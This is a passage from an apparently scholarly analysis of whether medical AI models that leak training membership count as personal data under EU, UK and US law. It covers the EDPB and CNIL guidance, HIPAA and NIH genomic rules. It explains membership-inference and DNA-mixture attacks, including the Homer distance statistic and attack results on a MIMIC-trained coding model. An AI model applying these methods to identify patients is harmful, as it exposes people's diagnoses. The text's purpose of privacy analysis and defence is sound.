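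## Whether a leaking model is personal data under European and UK law

A hospital needs a legal basis to store, share or use personal data, and the people the data describes have rights over it. The same rules apply to a diagnostic model if it counts as personal data, but if the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to it. For years, lawyers mostly treated trained models as trade secrets that fell outside data protection law. In *Algorithms that remember*, Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018) challenged that view using research on membership inference and on model inversion, in which an attacker recovers some of the training data.

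The argument about membership starts with an attacker who already has a file on named people. Suppose an insurer has a spreadsheet with a row for each applicant. It attacks a hospital's tumour model once per row and adds a column headed "in the training data". The insurer now knows something new about people it can name, even though it has recovered none of the hospital's records.

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice support the argument. In *Breyer* (2016), the court held that the information needed to identify someone does not have to be in one organisation's hands, so the spreadsheet and the model can belong to different companies. In *Nowak* (2017), it held that "any information" in the definition of personal data includes information that is neither sensitive nor private. Veale and colleagues conclude that the insurer's new column is personal data, even if the fact it records is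 trivial, and that a model open to such attacks may be personal data too.

A vulnerable model has been compared to a pseudonymised file, with the attacker's own data as the key. The comparison was made for model inversion and fits membership inference less well. Someone with the key to a pseudonymised hospital file can put names back on whole records, whereas a membership test only indicates whether a record the attacker already had was in the training data.

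### From "in the training data" to "relates to a person"

The insurer's new column is clearly about named people, but that doesn't mean the model is. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation illustrate this with the statement "Green is a popular colour". Someone might guess from it that Connor likes green. The guess is personal data about Connor, but the statement is not.

The board separates the two kinds of case with a criterion it calls No Inference. Data fails the criterion if someone can use it to draw a conclusion about one identifiable person, and that conclusion:

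- could affect the person's rights and interests;
- relies on the data in question;
- could not have come from general knowledge or from information about the wider population.

If nobody can trace how the conclusion came about, the board suggests producing the data twice, once with the person's records and once without. If the conclusion follows only from the version with the records, the data relates to that person. The membership game is almost the same experiment, with two trained models as the two versions. An ordinary medical inference, such as suspecting tuberculosis in a patient with a cough and weight loss, would work equally well with either model. But a membership attack that beats guessing always relies on the person's records, because it detects the difference between the two models.

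The requirement of an effect on the person is harder to meet, and here the draft demands more than Veale and colleagues, who count any fact about membership as personal data. Under the board's criterion, the model fails only if the fact could matter to the patient. Neil's presence in a general hospital's training data may not matter to him, but his presence in a cancer trial could.

The board covers membership inference under its own heading in the same part of the draft. Its example is a supposedly anonymous dataset about the members of a rowing club. If someone can work out that Alex was in the original data, they know that he belongs to the club. Similarly, if someone can work out that a person's data was used to train a model only on people with HIV, they know that the person has HIV. The board also applies the criterion to AI models, which it treats as aggregated data that someone can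 query for new information about a particular person.

The board's draft adds that membership can be the first step towards other inferences. Suppose a hospital publishes a table that counts diagnoses by sex, year of birth and part of the postcode. In a similar example in the draft, someone who knows these details about a patient, and also knows that the patient is in the data, can infer the diagnosis. An attacker usually finds it harder to learn that the patient is in the data. If the hospital also released a model trained on the same patients, an attacker with the patient's X-ray might learn this from the model. The board does not discuss this combination, but the risk follows from its reasoning, and a hospital that tests the table and the model separately would miss it.

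### The 2024 test for AI models

The EDPB's fullest statement on models is its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Irish regulator had asked whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The board answered that it does not always do so, and that regulators have to decide case by case. A model designed to reproduce information about people in its training data, such as one tuned to imitate a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous. Most diagnostic models are not designed to do this, but their parameters may still have "absorbed" personal data.

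Under the board's test, such a model is anonymous only if, for every person whose data went into it, the likelihood of someone obtaining their personal data from the model is "insignificant". This covers both extracting the data directly, including by statistical methods, and obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators must take into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

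The board lists factors for deciding what counts as "insignificant", including how unusual the records are, how the developer trained the model, what other information an attacker could get, and how much time and money that would take. It gives no numerical threshold, such as an AUC, a true-positive rate or an epsilon. A model that anyone can download may have to pass tougher tests than one that only a hospital's staff can use.

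The board does not say whether a model is personal data if an attacker can learn only who was in its training set. It mentions membership inference as something that may be possible "in realistic scenarios", and cites the papers by Shokri and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues, as well as the critique by Zhang and colleagues. The rowing club example in the later draft suggests that such a model can be personal data, at least when membership reveals something about the person.

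For testing, the board suggests attacks of several kinds:

- membership inference and attribute inference;
- exfiltration, in which an attacker gets data out of the model;
- regurgitation, in which a generative model repeats its training data;
- model inversion;
- reconstruction of training records.

Withstanding these attacks doesn't show that a model would resist others. Regulators should also look at the model's design, including any measures against overfitting and any use of differential privacy, and at documents showing who tested the model and how. If they can't confirm from the documents that the developer made the model anonymous, they may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. Critics such as Jebreel and colleagues ask whether anyone has shown a realistic attack, but a European regulator can still ask the developer to show that there isn't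 one.

The opinion leaves a large gap for medicine because it does not analyse the rules on special categories of data, which include health data. Much of it concerns legitimate interest, a legal basis that lets an organisation use data without consent if its interests outweigh the effect on people. To use health records on that basis, an organisation also needs an exception to the ban on using sensitive data.

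The board cites a ruling against Meta in which the Court of Justice considered sensitive and ordinary data collected together. If nobody can separate the two, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban on processing sensitive data, unless an exception applies. One could argue by analogy, though the board has not taken this position, that a model is health data as a whole if it reveals even one person's cancer, because nobody can separate that person's influence from the rest of the weights.

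### Models trained on records without a right to use them

The board's answer on unlawful training depends heavily on whether the model is anonymous.

| Situation | The board's view |
|---|---|
| The model retains personal data, and the organisation that trained it unlawfully also uses it | Regulators decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful. An order to delete the data would also prevent further use of it. |
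| The model retains personal data, and a different organisation uses it | Regulators should ask whether the new user checked where the data came from, for example whether it came from a data breach or whether a court had found an infringement. |
| The developer trained the model unlawfully but made it anonymous | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, so the unlawful training should not affect its use. |

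In each situation, regulators can still act against the original training. They can fine the developer or order it to erase the unlawfully used records. If that is impossible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model. The order has to be proportionate, and retraining the model without the records may be enough. National law can be stricter. The board notes that Italy's data protection code bars anyone from using data processed in breach of the rules.

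A company that trained on hospital records without permission has a strong reason to show that its model leaks nothing. In slides from April 2025, the EDPB secretariat summarised the rule for anonymised models and added that "the bar is high" (EDPB, 2025).

This also means that a hospital could prove misuse and still fail to show that the model is personal data. The random labels described earlier can provide strong evidence that a company used a dataset while revealing almost nothing about any one patient. The hospital could ask a regulator to punish the unlawful training, but to argue that the GDPR still covers the model, it would need a different test that measures each patient's exposure.

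### The French regulator's method

The CNIL, France's data protection authority, turns the board's opinion into a procedure in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (English page published January 2026). It expects anyone who trains a model on personal data to analyse whether the GDPR applies to the model and to keep a record of the analysis.

The developer first looks for signs that the model may have memorised personal data. The examples in the right-hand column come from the medical studies described earlier, not from the CNIL.

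| Warning sign | Medical example |
|---|---|
| Precise or identifying details in the training data | Clinical notes with names and dates |
| Rare or unusual records | A patient with a rare deformity and a metal implant |
| Exact or approximate duplicates | Text copied from one visit to the next |
| Many parameters for the amount of data | A large vision transformer trained on a few thousand skin images |
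| Overfitting | The model trained on Texas hospital stays |
| No differential privacy or similar guarantee | Most of the models that researchers have audited |
| Fine-tuning on personal data | An image foundation model adapted to one hospital's patients |
| Outputs that resemble the training data | A model that writes clinical notes |
| Successful published attacks on similar models | Chest X-ray classifiers and heart-recording encoders |

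A single sign of possible memorisation can be enough to require a test, and a model that shows none may still have memorised data. Almost every medical model shows at least one, so a hospital or company should expect to run attacks to test its model.

One of the CNIL's examples is a model that predicts the risk of lung cancer in people exposed to air pollution. The developer trains it on patients' locations, medical histories and habits, but the data include few patients from some areas. An attacker might use the model's scores for those patients to find out whether they have lung cancer. The CNIL considers these rare records sufficient reason to test the model. In another example, a network that recognises household appliances from electricity use may make more confident predictions for homes it was trained on, particularly those with an unusual appliance. This could reveal which households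 were in the training data.

The CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks and moving on to harder ones. In its example, a hospital pretrains a language model on public text and then fine-tunes it on pseudonymised medical reports, so that it can help write consultation reports. Simple queries extract personal data from the public text but nothing from the reports. The hospital can stop there and assume that the reports are just as easy to extract, or it can try harder attacks to measure the risk to the reports separately. The GDPR applies to the model either way, but the safeguards the hospital needs will differ, because leaking a public web page is less serious than leaking a patient's report.

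Membership inference is one of six kinds of test that the CNIL suggests for a model. Resistance to one kind does not imply resistance to another, so a single reassuring AUC does not rule out other leaks. A classifier might resist membership inference in black-box tests and still leak information through its weights. A note-writing model might never repeat a full report but still reveal whose reports it was trained on. The CNIL is helping to develop PANAME, a software tool for testing models.

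A hospital with a leaky model could also restrict how people use it, for example by putting it behind an interface, altering its outputs, requiring strong authentication and logging every query. The CNIL accepts that using such a system can fall outside the GDPR, but only if attacks on the system itself show that re-identification is very unlikely. Attack tests are always necessary for such a system, and in most cases for a model alone. The organisation that holds the model behind the interface still holds personal data.

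The CNIL also asks developers to check their conclusions regularly, because new attacks could succeed against a model that passed earlier tests. If someone extracts personal data from a supposedly anonymous model, the provider should prevent further attacks and try to find out whether anyone has exploited the weakness. It must decide whether a data breach has occurred. If the breach is likely to put people at risk, the provider must notify the CNIL within 72 hours, and if the risk is high, it must also inform the people affected.

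The duty to notify affected patients could be difficult to meet after a membership attack. An average result does not show which patients to contact, so a hospital that had never measured exposure patient by patient might have to warn everyone. The CNIL may accept that the provider met its obligations if it carried out a proper analysis and an unforeseeable new technique succeeded against the model. In serious cases, however, it may require the provider to retrain or withdraw the model.

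### Anonymous to whom?

The draft guidelines of July 2026 also address whose ability to identify people matters, a question the CNIL's procedure treats only briefly. The draft would replace advice from 2014 that, according to LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), was one of the main EU references on the subject for over a decade. Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) reports that the consultation closed on 30 October. The text may still change.

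The 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, mentioned earlier, concerned comments that the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected from the shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. The SRB sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told people it would do this. The Court of Justice accepted that coded data can be anonymous for some recipients, but held that the duty to inform people depends on what the collecting organisation knew at the time. By the same reasoning, a hospital that plans to give coded records to an AI company has to tell its patients, even if the company could never identify them.

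The ruling was about data files, but the draft's references to AI models suggest that the same approach applies to models. If so, a model could be personal data for one holder but not for another. The answers below are inferences from the draft's general rules, since the board does not work through these cases.

| Who holds a model that is open to membership attacks | Likely status |
|---|---|
| The hospital that trained it and still has the records | Personal data, because the hospital can match the model to named patients |
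| A cloud company that runs it on the hospital's instructions | The same as for the hospital, because the company acts on its behalf |
| An insurer with applicants' medical files | Personal data, if the attack is reliable enough for at least one applicant |
| A software company with no access to patient records | Possibly anonymous, unless it is likely to pass the model to someone who could identify patients |
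| A developer that posts the model online | Depends on what anyone likely to download it could do |

The last two rows follow from a strict rule in the draft. If an organisation is reasonably likely to pass data on, and the recipient may be able to identify people from it, the data becomes personal for the sender too. A developer that published a model therefore couldn't argue that the model isn't personal data just because the developer itself has no patient records.

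The EDPB also wants organisations to consider attackers who break the law. The Court of Justice has said that a method can be disregarded if a legal ban makes its use very unlikely. The board starts from the same position but says evidence can overturn it, for example if nobody enforces the ban, if the gains outweigh the penalties, or if similar breaches have already happened. In its example, a media company with outdated security wants to share data with a law-abiding public authority. Hackers might intercept the shared data and also steal the company's original files, so the company decides to improve its security before testing again. A membership attacker could get a patient's record the same way, as Kaissis suggested. For a hospital that has already suffered a cyberattack, the law against hacking would be a weak reason to dismiss this risk.

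A licence that forbids customers to attack the model can support technical protection but can't replace it. The board does not treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one, because the parties can change or ignore it.

The board also warns against assuming that an attacker would have no motive. Motives are hard to prove and can change, so it would carry little weight to argue, as Ghassemi does, that someone who already has a dozen laboratory results has little reason to attack a model. The board does allow an organisation to compare the value of what an attacker would learn with the effort and risk involved. Ghassemi's argument works better on those terms, because an attacker who learns almost nothing new about a patient gains little for that effort and risk.

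The board says that time and money would generally not stop someone from using existing techniques, and it expects AI agents to make attacks even cheaper. Its view is stricter than that of Jebreel and colleagues, who counted an attack as expensive if it needed two or more extra models. The remaining obstacle is often getting the patient's record, which may be hard.

### Whether one exposed patient is enough

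The EDPB says in paragraph 36 of the draft that a dataset is anonymous only if the likelihood of re-identification is insignificant for every person in it. Some people can be better protected than others, provided that everyone's protection meets this standard. If a few people remain identifiable, the organisation has to treat the whole dataset as personal data, unless it handles those people's records separately.

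The board wrote this paragraph about datasets, so applying it to a model is an inference. The inference is a small one, because the 2024 opinion already requires the likelihood to be insignificant "for any data subject". If the rule applies, an average attack AUC close to 0.5 can't show that a model is anonymous. The model's status would depend on the few highly vulnerable patients that Knolle and colleagues found, and their records could no longer be separated once training had finished.

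Under the draft, an attack can succeed even if it identifies only one person, and it doesn't need complete certainty. Its result has to be accurate and reliable enough for someone to distinguish that person from others and treat them differently. In the board's example, an attack on a company's salary data correctly infers one employee's salary but gives the attacker no way to tell which of its guesses is right, so the board considers it ineffective.

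An attacker who runs the full likelihood-ratio attack has two bell curves of scores for each X-ray, one from models trained on it and one from models trained without it. If the curves barely overlap, the attacker knows that the test is reliable for that patient. An attacker with one downloaded reference model gets a score but has much less idea how far to trust it for a particular image. The same patient might therefore be identifiable to a well-equipped attacker but not to a casual one, and a regulator would have to decide which attacker is reasonably likely.

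It is less clear how certain the attacker must be. The insurer in the earlier cancer-trial example could be only about 34% sure of each person it flagged. But if it raised all their premiums, it would be treating them differently, which is the board's measure of identification. The board asks for "sufficiently high confidence in the circumstances" but gives no number, so 34% may or may not be enough.

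A developer might reasonably object that this standard is too strict. If one detectable patient is enough, most medical models trained without differential privacy could be personal data. Veale and colleagues worked through what would follow, and some of the results are useful:

- **Information.** A company that received a model from someone else would have to tell patients where it came from. Since it would rarely know who they were, it might have to publish this instead, which would help people trace the trade in models.
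- **Erasure.** A patient could ask the company to remove her data, which would mean retraining the model or using machine unlearning.
- **Security.** A company that passed on a model without a legal basis could be responsible for a data breach if someone later attacked it.
- **Storage.** A company might have to retire a model when it no longer had a reason to keep the training data.

Some data protection rights are awkward to apply to a model. Patients have a right to object to some uses of their data, but each query to a model involves everyone's data at once, so one objection might stop all use of the model. Veale and colleagues think this would probably be disproportionate. They also doubt that patients could often prove that a model leaks, because the proof may depend on data that the attacker holds and that neither the patients nor a regulator can get.

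Their deeper objection is that rights would depend on a security flaw. Two patients might both want to know who is using a model trained on their scans, but only the one whose scan left a detectable trace would have a legal claim over the model. They call the idea worth exploring but "far from advisable as a foundation" for regulating algorithms. That is a good reason not to rely on membership tests as the main protection for patients, though it doesn't show that the law excludes leaking models.

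### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may change these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. Under one amendment, quoted by the National Law Review, information would not have been personal for an organisation that could not identify the person with the means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could.

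That sentence about later recipients would have helped model developers considerably. A software company that held no patient records could have sold a leaky model to an insurer, and the model would not have become personal data in the company's hands. The board's draft has the opposite rule. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor both objected to the change. The supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White.

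On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed on a Council position that drops the Commission's amendment and keeps the current definition. The position also adds wording on when someone is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

The Council did support easier rules for training, including a new Article 88bis stating that organisations can use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without asking for consent. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, points out that many developers already rely on this basis, although this is legally contested. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the Council wants to make most uses of data easier, often at the expense of privacy.

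The privacy group noyb objects much more strongly. In noyb's *AI* (2026), its founder, Max Schrems, calls the plan a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The group argues that the Council's safeguards are empty because they refer to duties that organisations already have, such as respecting a person's right to object. Businesses have the opposite complaint, and the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise says in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council is retreating from simplification.

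Article 88bis would matter less for hospital records than noyb's warning suggests, because legitimate interest does not lift the ban on using health data. The Council's support for an exception to that ban matters more. The exception would cover the development and use of AI with sensitive data, with more safeguards than the Commission proposed. How much this helps medical developers will depend on the final wording.

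None of this is law yet, so the existing definition still applies to models. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the groups in the European Parliament were still far apart in early October. Cornelißen reports that Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and then negotiate with the Council and the Commission.

### The European Health Data Space

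The European Health Data Space is an EU regulation that will give researchers and companies a common route to health records. It came into force in March 2025, but its rules on secondary use start to apply in March 2029 for most types of data and in March 2031 for others, such as genomic data. The purposes it allows include training and testing algorithms.

An applicant will request a permit from a national health data access body, stating what data it needs and why. It will normally receive anonymised data, or pseudonymised data if it shows that anonymised data would not be enough. It will have to work in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system from which it can download only non-personal data. The regulation forbids permit holders to re-identify patients, and forbids anyone to use the data for decisions that harm patients, such as refusing them insurance.

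Under these rules, a developer could train a tumour model inside the secure environment but presumably could not take it out if it counts as personal data. The access body would need something like the CNIL's procedure to decide whether it does, and under a strict reading of paragraph 36 it would have to consider the most exposed patients as well as the average patient. Using differential privacy during training might be the easiest way to satisfy the access body.

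The ban on re-identification would not solve the problem, because it binds permit holders, and an insurer or criminal who attacked a model after it left the environment might never have held a permit.

Patients will be able to opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, although countries can make exceptions for some important public purposes. An opt-out won't affect permits that an access body has already granted. If a patient opts out after a developer has trained a model on her records, a membership test may therefore still detect them, but a positive result would not show that anyone had ignored her choice.

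### The UK

The UK kept the GDPR's definition of personal data when it left the EU, but it doesn't have to follow the EDPB's guidelines or the *EDPS v SRB* ruling. In its March 2025 guidance on anonymisation, the ICO describes identifiability as a spectrum and asks organisations to reduce the risk of identification until it is "sufficiently remote". Like the EDPB, it accepts that the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another.

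Under the ICO's motivated intruder test, an organisation imagines someone who wants to identify a person in the data but has no prior knowledge of them. The intruder is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public records, and may ask people questions, but has no specialist hacking skills and doesn't commit burglary. If the intruder would probably fail, the risk may be low enough for the data to count as anonymous, although the ICO expects organisations to consider more capable attackers when the data might attract them.

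The ICO's basic test is easier for a model to pass than the EDPB's draft, because an ordinary intruder would not have a patient's X-ray or know how to train reference models. A hospital that applied only this test would overlook an insurer with medical files and a data science team, or a thief with stolen records. The ICO's more capable attacker seems appropriate for medical data. AI agents that can write and run an attack also make it harder to separate ordinary from specialist skills.

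The ICO's guidance on AI and data protection describes a model trained on hospital records to predict when patients will go home. An attacker who worked out that someone was in the training data would learn that the person had visited one of the hospitals during the period the data covers, even without recovering any of their record. The ICO treats this as a security risk that developers have to manage. It also advises developers to consider whether their models contain personal data, but it sets no attack score above which a model would count as containing it.

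## How US health privacy and genomic rules treat participation leakage

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, covers fewer organisations than the GDPR. Its Privacy Rule binds health plans, most hospitals and doctors, and the contractors that handle patient data for them. It protects health information that identifies someone or could reasonably be used to do so. Guidance from HHS, the US health department, says that a list linking named people to treatment at a certain clinic is protected, but a report giving the average age of a health plan's members as 45 is not, because nobody could use it to pick out a member.

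If a clinic trained a diagnostic model on its own patients, a reliable membership test could reveal that a named person was a patient there, even though the model, like an average, combines thousands of records into one set of numbers.

### Two routes to de-identification

A hospital can release health data freely once it has de-identified the data. It can do this in two ways under the current text of the rule, in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*.

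Under the Safe Harbor method, the hospital removes 18 types of identifier, including names, record numbers, full-face photographs, most places smaller than a state, and all dates more precise than a year. The 18th type covers any other unique number, characteristic or code. The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that someone could use what remains to identify a patient.

Under Expert Determination, a qualified statistician or scientist has to conclude that the risk of identification is "very small" and document the analysis. The expert considers what an anticipated recipient could do with the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. HHS sets no number for "very small" and accepts that data de-identified by either method still carries some risk. The Privacy Rule does not restrict what anyone does with the data afterwards, so a company that receives de-identified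 scans can train a model on them and publish it without breaching the rule, even if the model leaks participation.

Both methods were designed for files that leave a hospital, and they fit membership inference poorly. The attacker usually has the patient's name and record already. The rule refers to identifying "an individual who is a subject of the information". Read narrowly, this means putting a name to a nameless record, which a membership attacker never does. Read broadly, it includes finding out that Neil is one of the subjects. The wording allows either reading, but the broader one is more persuasive when everyone in the data has the same disease.

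A classifier's weights contain no list of names or dates to remove under HIPAA's Safe Harbor, so the main obstacle to treating them as de-identified would be the hospital's actual knowledge that they could identify a patient. HHS says that knowing about published re-identification studies does not by itself count as actual knowledge. A hospital would be in a harder position if its own audit had found 40 patients whom an attacker could detect almost every time. This gives hospitals a reason not to run audits, because an audit could provide that knowledge.

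Expert Determination allows more use of this evidence. An expert could attack the model, measure each patient's exposure and decide whether the likely recipients could exploit it. If a hospital sends the model to one partner that holds no patient records, the risk may well be very small. If it posts the model online, the anticipated recipients include insurers with medical files. The European test is stricter as written, since it requires an insignificant likelihood for every person and covers the means that people other than the recipient might use.

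All of this assumes that a model's weights are health information. HHS does not appear to have addressed that question in 2025 or 2026. Its guidance, which grew out of a 2010 workshop, answers no questions about trained models. The closest statement comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), an HHS agency, and applies only to genomic research data.

### A model trained on de-identified notes

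Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *De-identification is not enough*, tested whether removing identifiers from a model's training data protects against membership inference. They used hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, an older version of the public MIMIC collection, which its curators had already de-identified. They trained a model to assign each summary any of the 50 most common diagnosis and procedure codes. The attacker submitted a patient's summary and passed the model's 50 probabilities to a second classifier that had learned to tell members of the training data from non-members.

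With the full training set, the attacker's advantage was 0.47 and the AUC was 0.79. Sarkar and colleagues then trained the model on fewer notes and on shortened notes. The table shows some of their results. F1 measures coding accuracy, and a perfect score is 1.

| Training notes | Longest note (tokens) | Coding F1 | Attacker advantage | Attack AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,066 | 4,000 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
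| 8,066 | 1,500 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| 6,050 | 4,000 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| 6,050 | 1,500 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| 4,033 | 4,000 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 4,033 | 1,500 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.74 |

Leakage fell with fewer or shorter notes, though not in even steps. Shortening the notes also made the model worse at coding. Halving the number of full-length notes barely affected coding but cut the advantage from 0.47 to 0.38. This is surprising because smaller training sets usually encourage memorisation.

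The attack did not need any of the information that de-identification removes. An attacker with a patient's original note can remove the same 18 types of identifier and submit the rest, which still describes an unusual combination of symptoms, drugs and test results.

The attacker in the study started with the note and knew whose it was, so the study doesn't show that de-identification failed to remove identifying details. Sarkar and colleagues also did not train a comparison model on notes with the names left in, so they could not measure how much de-identification helps. They discuss an earlier experiment by Vakili and Dalianis that made a similar comparison and found that attacks worked about equally well on models trained on real and on pseudonymised text. Vakili and Dalianis concluded that membership attacks are a poor way to measure the benefit of replacing names, while Sarkar and colleagues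 concluded that replacing names doesn't protect against membership attacks. Both conclusions follow from the result. A hospital therefore needs a different test to check whether its notes still contain names, and a different defence to hide who took part.

The figures describe a worst case because the attacking classifier learned from the target model's outputs on known members and non-members, which a developer has and an outsider doesn't. They are also averages and don't include the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. An attack that flagged 73% of members and 26% of non-members would have an advantage of 0.47, but if only 1% of candidates were members, about 3% of its flags would be correct.

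Sarkar and colleagues also tried training the coding model on synthetic notes. They extracted key phrases from 4,033 de-identified notes and had GPT-3.5, a language model, write a new patient description around each set of phrases. They trained the model on these descriptions and attacked it with the real notes. The advantage was between 0.32 and 0.35, compared with 0.37 for a model trained on the same number of real notes of similar length. A model can therefore leak information about whether a patient's note was used to produce its training data, even if it was not trained on the note itself. Sarkar and colleagues advise developers not to publish models with full access to their probabilities where membership is sensitive, at least until there is a better defence.

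### The 2008 attack on pooled DNA

US regulators have acted on membership inference before, in genomics. In *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) developed a forensic method for determining whether a particular person's DNA is present in a mixture of DNA from many people. The method also worked on the tables that genetic studies published at the time.

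Genome-wide association studies compared people with and without a disease at hundreds of thousands of positions where human DNA commonly varies by one letter. Researchers kept each participant's DNA confidential but often published the frequency of each letter in each group. Most researchers thought that an average over a thousand people could not reveal anything about one of them.

For each position, the attacker needs three numbers. Y is the target's own frequency for a given letter, which is 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on whether they carry no copies, one or two. Pop is the letter's frequency in a reference population of similar ancestry, and M is its frequency in the study group. The distance statistic is

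D = |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|

D is positive when the target is closer to the study group than to the reference population. If a letter has a frequency of 30% in the reference population and 32% in the study group, D is 0.70 − 0.68 = 0.02 for someone with two copies and 0.30 − 0.32 = −0.02 for someone with none. One position reveals almost nothing, because the two groups differ slightly by chance.

The attacker therefore adds up D over many positions and divides the total by its standard error. For someone in neither group, the positive and negative values should roughly cancel. A participant's own DNA is part of M and shifts M slightly towards Y at every position, so the total is above zero.

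As a simplified example, suppose the study and the reference population each have 1,000 people of the same ancestry, and every letter has a true frequency of 30%. A participant shifts D by about 0.0003 per position on average, while chance differences between the groups are about fifty times as large. If the positions are independent, the total shift grows in proportion to the number of positions, but the noise grows only with the square root of that number, so the shift eventually exceeds the noise.

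| Positions compared | Participants detected at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | Under 1% |
| 10,000 | 14% |
| 50,000 | 93% |

Real studies covered far more positions than this, but neighbouring positions tend to be inherited together, so each adds less information. In laboratory mixtures, Homer and colleagues detected people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA.

Like a membership attack on a chest X-ray model, this attack requires the target's own data, here a detailed genetic profile. It also depends on a good reference population. In *Needles in the Haystack*, Braun and colleagues (2009) tested the method on public genotypes and found that its false-positive rates were considerably higher in practice than the original assumptions implied. Someone who did not take part can still score highly if they are a participant's sister or if their ancestry is closer to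 the study group's than to the reference population's.

### Why NIH closed the tables and reopened them

In late August 2008, NIH removed these tables from the open part of dbGaP, its database of genetic studies, and put them behind an application process to protect participants' confidentiality. The Wellcome Trust, a large British research funder, also restricted access to its tables. Studies published separate frequencies for people with and without the disease, so showing that someone was in the first group would reveal their diagnosis.

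In November 2018, NIH returned most of the tables to open access. After a decade of research on the attack and its limits, it judged that the risk to most participants was low. The restriction had also hindered doctors and researchers, who use these frequencies to judge whether a variant found in a patient is likely to cause disease. A variant that is common in healthy people, for example, probably doesn't cause a rare childhood illness. Institutions can still mark a study as sensitive, for instance because it covers a small isolated population or a stigmatised condition, and NIH then keeps its tables under controlled access.

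NIH still seems to hold this view. In a draft policy on controlled-access data, NIH (2025) says it may issue guidance listing data types that typically should not be under controlled access, and gives genomic summary results, its current name for these tables, as an example. NIH took comments on the draft until 18 March 2026.

NIH acted in 2008 without finding that the tables were identifiable under HIPAA or waiting for anyone to misuse them. Several features of the case made that easier than it would be for a hospital's diagnostic model. Membership in a disease group revealed a diagnosis. The attack used only published numbers and a formula that any geneticist could check, so nobody needed to train reference models or guess how a developer had trained a model. NIH also ran the database and could close access as a matter of policy. It had promised participants confidentiality and needed more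 people to volunteer.

No US agency holds hospitals' diagnostic models the way NIH holds genomic data. NIH's 2018 reversal is still relevant to them, because it kept restrictions on the studies in which membership mattered most and lifted them for the rest. A similar approach to medical AI would restrict access to a model trained on HIV patients and leave a general chest X-ray model open. It would not protect the few highly exposed patients in the general model, but an attacker would learn much less about them than about the HIV patients.

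### Generative models trained on genomic data

Researchers who want individual-level genomic data from NIH have to apply for it and sign a Data Use Certification. They may not share the data, or anything NIH counts as a "data derivative", with people who lack approval. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, which NIH released on 28 March 2025, extended that term to generative models trained on the data, including their parameters.

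An approved researcher can train such a model if NIH has approved the use. But they can share it only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they can't keep it when the project closes. They can apply to renew the project to keep using the model. The notice also bars researchers from entering the data into public AI tools.

NIH calls the restriction a temporary pause in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), which sought advice on how to stop models from memorising and leaking data and named membership attacks as one route. Responses were due by 16 July 2025. NIH has promised further guidance but does not appear to have issued any, so the pause still seems to apply. Its *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026), from April 2026, requires developers who build tools and infrastructure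 with controlled data to destroy all derivatives at the end of a project, but does not mention AI models.

NIH thus treats a generative model's weights much more strictly than the frequency tables that Homer and colleagues attacked. One likely reason is that statisticians can calculate how easily a table reveals that someone took part. A generative model might also reproduce parts of someone's genome, and nobody can calculate that risk from its weights. The March 2025 notice covers only generative models and does not specify whether a classifier that predicts disease from DNA is also a derivative, although the membership attacks on medical classifiers suggest that it can leak participation too.

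A researcher whose model showed no leakage in a careful audit would face the same restrictions as one whose model reproduced its training data. These uniform restrictions are simple to enforce, but they give researchers no reason to use differential privacy.

### PhysioNet's terms for models

PhysioNet, a repository run by a laboratory at MIT, distributes the MIMIC hospital data that many studies in this field use. People who want the sensitive collections have to complete training, gain approval as credentialed users, and sign an agreement. The current licence prohibits them from trying to identify anyone in the data or sharing access, and allows them to use the data only for scientific research. Neither the licence nor the agreement mentions models.

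PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) tells researchers to treat any model derived from MIMIC as containing sensitive information, and to share such models on PhysioNet under the same agreement as the original data. PhysioNet's submission rules also prohibit a derived project from having looser access terms than its source, and state that work derived from MIMIC is shared under the MIMIC agreement.

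PhysioNet, like NIH, treats the model as if it were the data, without requiring any test of leakage. The attack by Sarkar and colleagues on a model trained on MIMIC notes somewhat supports that caution. Taken literally, though, the terms would stop a hospital from using a MIMIC-trained model from PhysioNet to treat patients, because treatment isn't scientific research.

The guidelines also don't keep every such model off the open internet. One of the chest X-ray models that Knolle and colleagues attacked was trained on MIMIC images, and anyone could download it from a public library without signing PhysioNet's agreement.

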